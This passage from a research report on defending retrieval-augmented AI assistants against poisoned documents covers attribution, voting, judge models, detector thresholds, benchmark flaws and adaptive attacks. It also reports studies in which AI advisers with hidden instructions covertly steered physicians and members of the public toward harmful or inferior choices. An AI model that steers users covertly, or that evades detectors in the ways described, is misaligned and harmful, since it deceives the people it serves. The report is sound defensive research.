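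Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the problem. A passage's Shapley value is the average change it makes when the passages are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the example, whichever planted page comes first adds 0.90 and the other adds 0, so each has a value of 0.45. When contributions overlap only partly, leaving one out at a time still understates them, though less severely. In a case from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two AI agents had reference contributions of 3 and 11, but leaving one out at a time gave 0 and 8.

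The number of combinations doubles with each extra passage, so researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, looked for a cheaper search. Their method splits the passages into groups, scores each group, keeps the most influential ones, halves them and repeats until single passages remain. They tested it on searches that returned 50 passages, with five PoisonedRAG texts planted for each question, and had every method name five suspects. The ranges cover three question sets:

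| Method | Share of suspects that were planted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 24–34% | 19–33 |
| Give the model each passage alone | 75–87% | about 2 |
| Shapley values from ten random orders | 71–82% | 108–152 |
| TracLLM | 78–89% | 96–144 |

Giving the model one passage at a time was nearly as accurate as TracLLM, because each PoisonedRAG text works alone, and it was at least about fifty times faster. But when the researchers split an attack across two texts that only worked together, this method found 36% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 91%.

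An attack can also combine a planted passage with a genuine one. Leave-one-out would then flag both, since removing either would stop the model from giving the attacker's answer. This seems hard to do. Dahal and Xiong tried it on 311 questions, and the attacker's answer depended on both passages in only 7. With a larger model, there were no such cases.

### TRACE and the search for a source

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure influence without removing anything. Their method, TRACE, uses gradients, which show how strongly a tiny change in a token's embedding would change the probability of a given piece of text. It runs before the model answers:

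1. In each retrieved document, find the tokens that most affect the probability of a neutral opening, "Yes, the answer is:". Ignore punctuation, common words and words from the question.
2. Keep the words or phrases that turn up in several documents.
3. Put each of these in place of the neutral opening and look for the most influential tokens again.
4. Raise an alarm if the same tokens recur across documents.

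At a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and flagged 13% of clean searches. It also identified at least part of the attacker's chosen answer in about 81% of the attacks, which would give an investigator a starting point. On Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE took about 1.2 seconds per question at a more sensitive setting, while RAGForensics, an earlier method that queries a language model about the passages, took about 9 seconds.

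TRACE detects agreement between documents, so it can also flag honest documents that agree. When Chen and colleagues tested it on 17 clean searches in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false-positive rate rose to 39%. In a hospital, it is normal for three guidelines to all recommend A. TRACE's balanced setting also requires a phrase to recur in four of the five documents, so a single planted page in the style of CorruptRAG should pass undetected unless honest pages happen to share its key words.

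Traceback methods start later, after someone has decided that an answer is wrong, and look for the text that caused it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* sorts them by whether they identify a segment of the input, a whole document or a dataset. Recent work has pushed in several directions:

- *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) searches beyond the passages that the model saw, because a planted text ranked just below the cutoff would move up once the others are gone. It widens the search until at least half of the groups of texts it tries no longer produce the wrong answer.
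- *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) looks for the exact span of characters responsible. It works from logs and repeated runs, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals.
- *AttnTrace* takes about 10 seconds per answer, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM, and on HotpotQA it raised the share of correct suspects from 80% to 95%.
- *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score. A faster estimate of those scores would still be close to zero for two planted pages that hide each other.

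All of these need a suspicious answer first. If a patient could reasonably take B, nobody has a reason to trace a recommendation of B. The hospital could instead run traceback on a random sample of recommendations for B and check whether the same few documents keep coming up.

### Answering from each passage alone

Voting is meant to limit a planted passage's influence without identifying the passage. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach as RobustRAG. The system has the model answer separately from each retrieved passage, or from each small group of passages, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer.

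Free-text answers are hard to tally because different wordings, such as "drug A" and "A is the preferred option", can express the same choice. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps the frequent ones. The model then writes the final answer from those keywords, without access to the passages. A second version combines the next-token probabilities from the separate runs.

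Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages, and taken one at a time, seven lead to A and three to B. Each time the attacker turns a passage for A into one for B, A loses a vote and B gains one:

| Passages flipped | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | B |

Each flipped passage cuts the four-vote lead by two, so the result survives one flip, but two force a tie. In general, the result holds as long as the lead is more than twice the number of flips, so a unanimous vote of ten would survive four. Adding a new page has the same effect as a flip if it pushes a vote for A out of the top ten, and no effect if it replaces a vote for B.

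This arithmetic holds whatever the planted text says, an advantage over detectors that look for particular signs. Xiang and colleagues used it to work out, for each question, whether any possible planted passage could make the final answer wrong, even if the attacker knew the whole system. They mostly studied one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and for 38% they could prove that the answer would stay correct. Other answers may also stay correct under a given attack, but this isn't proven. Against PoisonedRAG and planted instructions, RobustRAG cut attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

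The vote gives no protection once the attacker holds the majority. If seven of the ten passages are planted, they will outvote the three genuine ones and the system will reliably return B. Xiang and colleagues point out that a person with only those passages could do no better. An attacker can also succeed with fewer than half of the passages, because only useful ones count. Off-topic passages add no votes for A, and Zhang and colleagues found that useful ones are often scarce. If only two of the top five support A, two planted passages are enough for a tie.

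Filtering passages before the vote can help an attack succeed. Suppose the system retrieves six honest passages and four planted ones, and the filter discards three of the honest ones as near-duplicates. The planted passages then win the vote four to three. Mohanty and colleagues found this kind of failure in their own system. They had derived that it would hold until half the evidence was poisoned, but the measured limits on three corpora were 21%, 25% and 56%. Under attack, it failed more consistently than the undefended system because it discarded clean evidence and then voted on what was left.

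Isolation also loses information. In the hospital, the guideline lists the drugs that treat the infection, and the dosing table shows which of them are unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Neither answers the doctor's question alone. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword vote on 100 HotpotQA questions, which also need facts from more than one passage. With one planted text per question, the vote removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses and introduced it into 15 others. On NQ, whose questions are simpler, the vote reduced the number of responses containing the attacker's answer by a net 22. These counts include responses that mention the attacker's answer only to reject it, so some of the 15 new cases may be harmless.

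### Later versions of the vote

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the information. It still gets an answer from each passage, but uses the answers only to find contradictions. It then gives the model the full text of the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it uses the one with higher-ranked documents.

If the contradiction test never made a mistake, this method would remove every planted passage as long as fewer than half of the passages were planted. For a test that does make mistakes, Shen and colleagues prove only that the chance of failure shrinks quickly as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth are malicious and the error rates are low enough. Their contradiction-detection model was right about 91% of the time on ordinary test sentences and 70% on deliberately difficult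 ones.

The tie-break, which prefers higher-ranked pages, was designed for web search, where companies have spent decades making high ranks hard to fake. In the hospital's corpus, rank measures only similarity to the question. An attacker can write a page that closely matches the question, so the tie-break could favour the attacker.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *PRA-RAG* to the computation needed to generate so many answers. Their method compares the embeddings of small subsets of passages and looks for a tight cluster that contains more than half of the subsets. It needs most subsets to be entirely clean, which is a stricter condition than most passages being clean. Ten passages form 45 pairs. With two planted passages, 28 pairs are clean, a majority. With three, only 21 are clean, so the condition fails even though seven of the ten passages are clean. On MS-MARCO with 20%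 of the retrieved texts poisoned, Tan and colleagues report a 1% attack success rate and 71% accuracy. They prove a limit on how far the combined embedding can move, but not that the answer stays the same.

A second search can help when the first has returned mostly planted pages. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats each answer generated from a single passage as a candidate. For each candidate, the system rewrites the question to include it and searches again, leaving out the documents that produced the candidates. In the hospital, a search for B in patients with weak kidneys might bring back the dosing table that the planted page had pushed out of the results. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker may have planted pages for the second search too.

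In all these designs that generate separate answers, a model still reads the raw planted text. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) first converts each passage into a structured list of claims, so the agents that weigh the evidence never see the passage's persuasive wording. It also warns that agents sharing the same corrupted passages can amplify the error, so adding agents is not in itself a defence.

### A second model as judge

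The simplest check to set up is to show the passages to another language model and ask whether any of them look poisoned. Ren and colleagues tried this with four models that had no special training for the task:

| Judge | AUROC on 2Wiki | AUROC on HotpotQA | AUROC on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
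| Qwen3 30B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Llama was barely better than chance. Its F1 score was 0.68, but half of the test items were poisoned, so a judge that flagged every item would score 0.67. The smallest Qwen model did best, and Ren and colleagues suggest that larger models may trust retrieved text more. Four models are too few to establish such a trend, and because all four were fairly small, the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do.

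A hospital that just tells its assistant to be careful, instead of using a second model, could make the assistant more likely to endorse an attacker's claim. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on NQ. Each question had one planted text, and another language model scored the answers. Dahal and Xiong don't establish why the share rose.

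A judge's input may also include the results of earlier checks, such as a note that a document passed the ingestion filter. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied how models treat such notes in a different field, the search for security flaws in code. They gave 11 model configurations pairs of functions, one flawed and one fixed, along with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were false, listing a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

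False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. If medical judges behave the same way, a wrong label such as "no contraindications found" is more dangerous than a wrong warning, because the judge is less likely to verify it.

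Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably solve this. The best one worked in development but failed on new data. Verifying each note against the code in a separate call, then showing the judge which notes had failed, did help. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

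The method needs a reliable source to check claims against. In Liu and Gao's study, that source was the code itself. The hospital could check a claim about dosing against the approved dosing table, but to check a claim that B is the usual choice, the judge would turn to the ward usage figures, which the attacker may also have altered.

Medical judges can also be swayed by colleagues who sound confident. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 308 clinical questions. When a supposed clinician disagreed and offered a plausible but invented argument for a wrong answer, the models abandoned about 30% of their correct decisions. Without an argument, the clinician's rank affected the result. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a medical student's answer in 3.5% of the cases where the two differed, and to a specialist's in 14.4%. A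 planted page written as the opinion of a senior infectious-disease consultant might therefore persuade the judge for the same reasons it persuaded the assistant.

### What access each check needs

Many hospitals would rent a model that runs on another company's computers. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that such services typically don't reveal attention or the full probabilities that standard leave-one-out tests need. A hospital using such a service therefore can't do several of the checks, although the company that runs the model still could.

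| Check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| D-SCAN, RevPRAG and other internal detectors | Attention weights or activations |
| TRACE | The model's weights, to compute gradients |
| Leave one out, Shapley values, TracLLM | The probability of a given answer, and control over which passages the model sees |
| RobustRAG's keyword vote, ReliabilityRAG | Control over which passages the model sees |
| RobustRAG's token-by-token version | Next-token probabilities as well |
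| A second model as judge | The text of the retrieved passages |

*AttnTrace* assumes that an investigator who cannot see inside the original model will run the same passages and answer through an open one, such as Llama 3.1 8B. This can point to a suspicious passage, but the original model may have relied on different text.

The hospital's other option is to estimate the probability by asking the same question 100 times with all the passages and 100 times without one of them, and counting how often B comes first in each set. If B comes first about half the time, only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more would stand out clearly from chance. Testing five passages would take 600 runs for one question, which might be acceptable in an investigation but not while a doctor is waiting for the answer.

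A hospital that buys a finished assistant may have even less access. If the product shows only a ranking and a few links, staff can't choose which passages the model reads and may not see all of them. The hospital would then need the vendor to run the checks, or a contract that gives staff the retrieved passages and a way to rerun a question without some of them.

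## What detection rates mean at the threshold in use

A hospital that can run these checks still has to decide how many alarms to accept. The decision depends on the detector's error rates, how rare steering is, and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose doctors ask the assistant 10,000 questions, and someone has steered 10 of the answers. A detector has a recall of 95%, meaning it catches 95% of the steered answers and misses 5%. Its false-positive rate is also 5%. On average, it catches 9.5 of the 10 steered answers and flags 499.5 of the 9,990 clean ones, so less than 2% of its roughly 509 alarms are real.

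With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises about 10 false alarms, so about half of its roughly 20 alarms are real. Perfect recall would have added only half a real alarm to the first detector's total. In practice, a stricter threshold also lowers recall, but even if recall fell to 50%, 5 of about 15 alarms would be real.

Nobody knows how often steering happens in hospitals, so the figure of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, fewer than a tenth of the second detector's alarms are real. Test sets usually contain a much higher share of corrupted cases. On a set that is half corrupted, 95% of the first detector's alarms would be real, which would make the detector look excellent.

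A false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per piece or per text. A detector that checks a text in pieces, and flags the whole text if any piece looks suspicious, has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the false-positive rate for the whole text as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of pieces and p is the false-positive rate for each piece. At 1% per piece, a 2,000-word document checked in 402 overlapping pieces has a 98% chance of being wrongly flagged. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors may cluster. In the hospital, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of passages and screens five per question would raise a false alarm on about 4.9% of questions, close to the rate of the first detector above.

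*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect in detectors that look for instructions planted in the data an AI agent receives from its tools. On one benchmark, a widely used detector flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs. Because a task usually involves several outputs, these false alarms were enough to interrupt 69% of the tasks.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Let p be the probability that an item is corrupted, given everything the detector knows about it. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Letting the item through costs p × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is cheaper when:

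p × M > (1 − p) × F

Divide both sides by F and write ρ for M / F. The condition becomes pρ > 1 − p, which rearranges to:

p > 1 / (1 + ρ)

Kumar and Sahaym take this rule from Elkan's 2001 work on cost-sensitive learning. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, ρ is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The more harmful a miss is, the lower the threshold.

Suppose a false alarm costs a pharmacist 10 minutes, and the hospital considers a missed steered recommendation as bad as losing 90 minutes. Then ρ is 9 and the threshold is 10%. An alarm from the detector with a 5% false-positive rate has less than a 2% chance of being real, so it isn't worth checking. An alarm from the one with a 0.1% rate has a chance of about 49%, so it is. The totals for 10,000 questions, counted in false alarms, confirm this:

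| Detector | False alarms | Steered answers missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 5% false positives | 499.5 | 0.5 | 504 |
| 0.1% false positives | 10 | 0.5 | 14.5 |

Using the first detector results in more than five times as much harm as using no detector. It would be worth using only if a miss did more than about 53 times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss could be that harmful if the drug might kill the patient, but probably not if the choice is between two defensible antibiotics.

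The rule requires a real probability, and a detector's score may not be one. Suppose a detector trained on data in which half the documents were corrupted gives a page a score of 0.90. In that data, the score means odds of 9 to 1 that the page is corrupted. If only one page in 1,000 is corrupted in the hospital's corpus, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. To reach the 10% threshold, the page would need a score of about 0.991. This correction assumes that the hospital's corrupted and clean pages each look like their counterparts in the training data.

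Kumar and Sahaym tested the rule on their own detector, comparing it with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and with a version of the rule that also considered the document's source. In 12 of the 26 combinations of document collection and attack, all three made the same decision on every document. In five of those 12, ρ was 1, so the rule's threshold was also 0.5. In the other seven, nearly all scores were so close to 0 or 1 that moving the threshold changed no decisions. Scores that extreme can be a sign that the test is too easy.

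### Benchmarks that give the poison away

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned documents to see how many used poison that contains a copy of the target question, as PoisonedRAG's does. Eight definitely did. Another five used poison with a different giveaway, such as an unusual length or a planted text repeated up to ten times. Two used poison with neither, and the published material on the remaining six was not enough to tell. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-positive rate at the operating point.

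To find out how much the copied question helps, they deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's passages for the NQ questions, then ran ten defences on both versions. The table shows three of these defences and a crude reference test that does little more than look for the question in the passage. RAGuard, the filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, uses perplexity and similarity to the question. TrustRAG and RAGDefender look for groups of similar passages.

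| Detector | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it | False-positive rate, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| Question match alone | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

The crude test beat RAGuard on both kinds of error when the poisoned text contained the question. A high detection rate on such text is therefore weak evidence that a filter can detect anything about the poison other than the question.

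Dropping the question hardly weakened the attack in this experiment, because the search still retrieved 93% of the shortened passages. But the collection held only about 24,000 documents. In the original PoisonedRAG tests on the much larger NQ collection, the false passage succeeded less often without the question, so dropping it to avoid a filter may make an attack less effective.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better, but they depend on another feature of the same attack, which plants five similar passages for each question. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five search results for each of 100 questions. All five results were planted for 86 questions, and the filter left the model with no passages for 84. That counts as nearly perfect removal, although the doctor would get no evidence from the corpus for those 84 questions.

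### A good ranking and a useless threshold

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 scores every poisoned document 0.9 and every clean one 0.1. It makes no mistakes. An attacker then edits the poisoned documents so that they all score 0.3. They still rank above every clean document, so the AUROC is still 1, but the detector catches none of them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking quality, which AUROC measures, from deployment decision quality, which depends on the threshold, and tests detectors on both.

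Kumar and Sahaym produced a similar case with a detector they trained themselves. On a medical collection, it initially caught every planted document without flagging a clean one. The planted documents were shorter than nearly all the clean ones, and the detector had learned to flag short documents. The researchers then padded the planted documents to a normal length with shuffled words from clean ones.

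| Measure after padding | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.953 |
| Miss rate at the detector's own threshold | 98.6% |
| Miss rate at a threshold that flags 5% of clean documents | 32.1% |

The detector had almost stopped working at the threshold in use, even though its AUROC of 0.953 would look respectable on its own. RAGuard had the same AUROC before the deletion, when it missed 19.1%.

Lowering the threshold here recovers much of the lost detection but causes more false alarms. In other tests, no threshold could have helped. When the poisoned documents were of normal length and did not copy the question, the detector's AUROC on the medical collection fell to 0.503, which is about chance. But this disguise also made the documents harder to retrieve, and the search returned only 18% of them.

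The 98.6% miss rate is partly due to one badly designed detector. Removing document length from its inputs cut the miss rate on the padded poison to 2.6%, and a different type of model with all the original inputs missed none of it. But the same padding also raised the miss rate of the first stage of TrustRAG, a published method, from 0% to 82.7%.

Kumar and Sahaym are frank about the limits of their study:

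- Each result rests on 40 test questions, one retriever and collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents.
- In three of the four collections they generated the poison themselves from published templates.
- Seven of the defences are their own re-implementations. A mistake in one had made it appear to block most clean documents, until they corrected it.
- Their warning signs, copied questions and unusual lengths, are meant to identify benchmarks that are too easy. For individual defences, they pointed in the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases.
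- They never tested whether a filter can distinguish poison from a legitimate correction.

The last omission matters most to the hospital, whose corpus depends on corrections. The deletion experiment is the most convincing part of the paper because it uses the original attackers' text and changes one thing.

### Results on other data

A detector can also fail because the buyer's data differ from the test data. Liu ran 15 detectors on three sets of material. BIPIA contains emails, tables and code. AgentDojo has the outputs of office, banking and travel tools, and τ-bench has customer-service records. For each set, Liu chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the clean items. These are the shares of planted instructions that four of the detectors caught:

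| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard, whose training data included 1,116 full BIPIA examples, did best in the first column. Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on material resembling tool outputs, did best on both of the other sets. False-positive rates were more consistent across sets, as detectors with many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to have many on τ-bench too. All these detectors look for instructions, so the figures don't measure how well they catch false statements of fact. The figures also make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Liu set each threshold on the same clean items used to score the detector.

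Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on its ordinary test data wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security topics. Extra training on hard examples written for the purpose nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but not on harmless texts from public collections. When Shire and Kim trained one model five times with different random seeds, the best threshold on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

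Their harmless texts were deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate of a third is not an estimate of the rate in daily use. But hospitals also have difficult texts, such as genuine notices that tell doctors to switch from A to B. *Semantic Chameleon* also found that detection difficulty varied widely between collections. In exploratory tests with small samples, it differed by a factor of 13 to 62 between an encyclopedia and a security forum.

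Planting more documents can also make detection harder. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unusual gaps or spread in the passages' retrieval scores, with the threshold set to flag 1% of clean searches. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, two of the detectors each caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96 such answers, and their AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46. All five retrieved passages were now planted, so there were no clean scores to contrast with the planted ones.

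### Defences that introduce wrong answers

Most evaluations report the attack success rate with and without the defence. A defence may stop some wrong answers but cause others, and the difference between the two rates can hide this harm. Dahal and Xiong therefore compared the answers to each question under all four combinations of clean or poisoned searches and defence on or off.

Adapted versions of TrustRAG's filter and its method for resolving conflicts between sources were run together on 100 HotpotQA questions, each with one planted passage. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's text. The defence stopped 20 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 20 others succeeded only when it was in use, so the total stayed at 60.

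The researchers then read all 40 changed answers. They found that 16 of the 20 apparent successes for the defence were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 apparent new failures were. The other 14 answers mentioned the attacker's claim in order to question or reject it. The defence therefore helped more than the text match suggested, but it also gave six people a wrong answer they would not otherwise have received.

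When a language model judged the answers, the number endorsing the attacker's claim also fell, from 35 to 11. The judge could not classify about ten answers in each group. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, it could not determine whether 147 of the defended answers were correct, perhaps partly because TrustRAG's answers were long. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether, or how much, the protection worsened answers to questions that were never attacked. The defences were also adaptations, so the counts may not apply to the original systems.

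### Attackers who know the detector

Mohanty and colleagues describe three studies from the wider field of adversarial machine learning that tested defences against adaptive attackers. One defeated ten detection methods, another found that seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference gave only apparent protection, and a third broke thirteen more defences. Mohanty and colleagues' own defence failed against a much simpler attack, which changed the format of the poisoned documents.

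Kumar and Sahaym tested their detector against a more persistent attacker, which swapped words in each poisoned document and checked whether the altered version got through, making up to 500 attempts per document. With this method, 97.7% of the poisoned documents passed. The attacker only needed to know whether a document had reached the model, and a hospital assistant that links to its sources shows this to anyone who can ask it a question.

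A failed attack may show only that the attacker was weak. *Semantic Chameleon* tested a defence that combines embedding search with keyword matching. The attack got its two planted documents retrieved together in 19 of 50 trials against ordinary embedding search, but never against the combined search, even after keywords were added to the documents in 25 different ways. A stronger attack, which optimised the documents for both kinds of matching at once, worked against the combined search in 20% to 44% of trials, depending on the settings.

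He also found that adaptive attackers did no better than the ordinary attack on building regulations. But one of them had produced no poisoned text for 40 of the 72 questions, and in a later round, two attackers faced a system without the layer they had been designed to evade, so these results give little reassurance about an attacker with more time or a better idea.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, including work on privacy and copyright as well as poisoning. Of these, 108 (92%) report an improvement, but only 48 (41%) satisfied the reviewers on adaptive testing. Papers on poisoning and related attacks did a little better, at 51%. The reviewers had serious concerns about 72 papers because they gave single figures without any measure of uncertainty. Only one paper fully satisfied them on independence, since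 the inventors of a defence almost always test it themselves.

### Questions for a vendor

A buyer who hears that a product "detects 95% of poisoned documents" could ask:

- What are the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold you will set for us, and are they per passage, per document or per question?
- How many clean items did you test? If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 items, its true rate could still be about 1%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without a false alarm.
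- Did you measure the false-positive rate on data you hadn't used to set the threshold? One filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested had a target of 1% and flagged 10.3% of clean documents.
- How did you make the poisoned documents? Does the detector still work if you remove copied questions, match the length of clean documents and plant one document instead of five?
- What did you train the detector on, and may we test it on our own documents, including last year's safety notices and guideline changes?
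- With the detector on, how many questions that the assistant used to answer correctly does it now get wrong or refuse to answer?
- Who tried to defeat it, what did they know about it, and how many attempts did they have? For the attacks that you stopped, did the search still retrieve the altered documents, and did they still contain the false claim?

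## Whether people notice that the advice has been steered

Every detector misses some corrupted inputs, so some steered recommendations will reach the doctor who writes the prescription. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, point out that the European Union's AI Act calls for people to oversee AI systems in high-risk fields such as healthcare, and to accept or reject their output.

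A doctor who prescribes A despite the assistant's ranking has resisted the steering and protected one patient. A doctor who realises that something is wrong with the assistant and reports it may protect every later patient, because the report can start an investigation. Most experiments measure only whether people resist bad advice, though in a few the researchers also ask participants whether they noticed anything.

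### Automation bias and its two errors

Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice, in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors it causes. In a commission error, a person adopts wrong output without evaluating it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

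A single planted page could cause both errors in the hospital. A doctor who prescribes B because the assistant ranked it first makes a commission error. If the page has also pushed the dosing table out of the search results, the assistant shows no warning about weak kidneys. A doctor who then skips their usual dose check because they saw no warning makes an omission error.

The usual explanation is that checking advice takes attention and effort, while following it takes very little. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a version of this explanation by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have.

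If that is right, people should defer more when an answer is hard to check and when they are short of time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, supports the first prediction. It reports that users defer more as the output becomes harder to verify independently. Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting studies on time pressure.

The bias also occurs with technology much older than language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

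Following good advice from software helps patients, so doctors can't solve the problem by ignoring it all. Sánchez (2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 participants in *Augmentation or erosion?*. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Doctors therefore have to accept good advice and reject bad advice, and the experiments below test how well people can tell them apart.

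### Physicians and a model instructed to mislead them

The most direct test of deliberate steering on doctors is *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, published in October 2026. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from a conversational AI.

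Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. One set told the model to steer the physician towards correct options, and the other told it to steer towards harmful ones. A group of experts had agreed in advance which options were which. The experiment covered 2,485 decisions that the model was trying to influence:

| Physician's decision | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
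|---|---|---|
| Correct | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful | 2% | 49% |
| Neither | 15% | 26% |

With the harmful instructions, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 under the other instructions. Clinical experience gave no clear protection.

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. The other 49 reported something, but only two suspected systematic steering or manipulation. The rest may have taken the strange answers for the ordinary mistakes people expect from AI. A hospital that received such reports might log them as software errors and never look for an attacker.

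The 47-percentage-point gap in harmful-decision rates overstates the harm a steered assistant would do compared with having no assistant. Both versions of the model steered physicians, in opposite directions, so the comparison has no neutral baseline. Physicians working alone on these difficult cases would probably have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time. Even so, a rate of 49% is strong evidence that specialists do not reliably reject harmful advice in their own field.

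### Advisers with a hidden objective

Members of the public did not reliably notice steering either. *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with 233 participants. It was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises it. Participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, each with one good option and three inferior ones. They rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, then rated the options again.

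One adviser was neutral. A second had a hidden objective, written into its instructions as a score: 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and 0 for the best one. A third had the same objective and a list of established psychological tactics.

The hidden objective raised the share of participants who came to prefer an inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. It multiplied the odds of this by roughly five to eight. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) overstates the result as choosing badly "five to eight times more often". A rise from 30% to 70%, for example, multiplies the odds by 5.4 but the frequency by 2.3.

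The participants also gave feedback on the advisers. The helpfulness ratings below are from the PNAS version of the paper. The suspicion figures are from an earlier version, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and count people who mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked.

| Adviser | Financial: called it helpful | Financial: suspected a motive | Emotional: called it helpful | Emotional: suspected a motive |
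|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 0% | 87.2% | 2.5% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 13.2% | 86.5% | 8.1% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 28.9% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The tactics did not reliably increase the shift in preferences, but in the financial decisions about twice as many people became suspicious when they were used. With only about 40 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, an attacker does better without the tactics, and staff who have learned to look for pressure or flattery will be looking for signs that an attacker has reason to avoid. The figures may also understate suspicion, since some people who had doubts may not have mentioned them.

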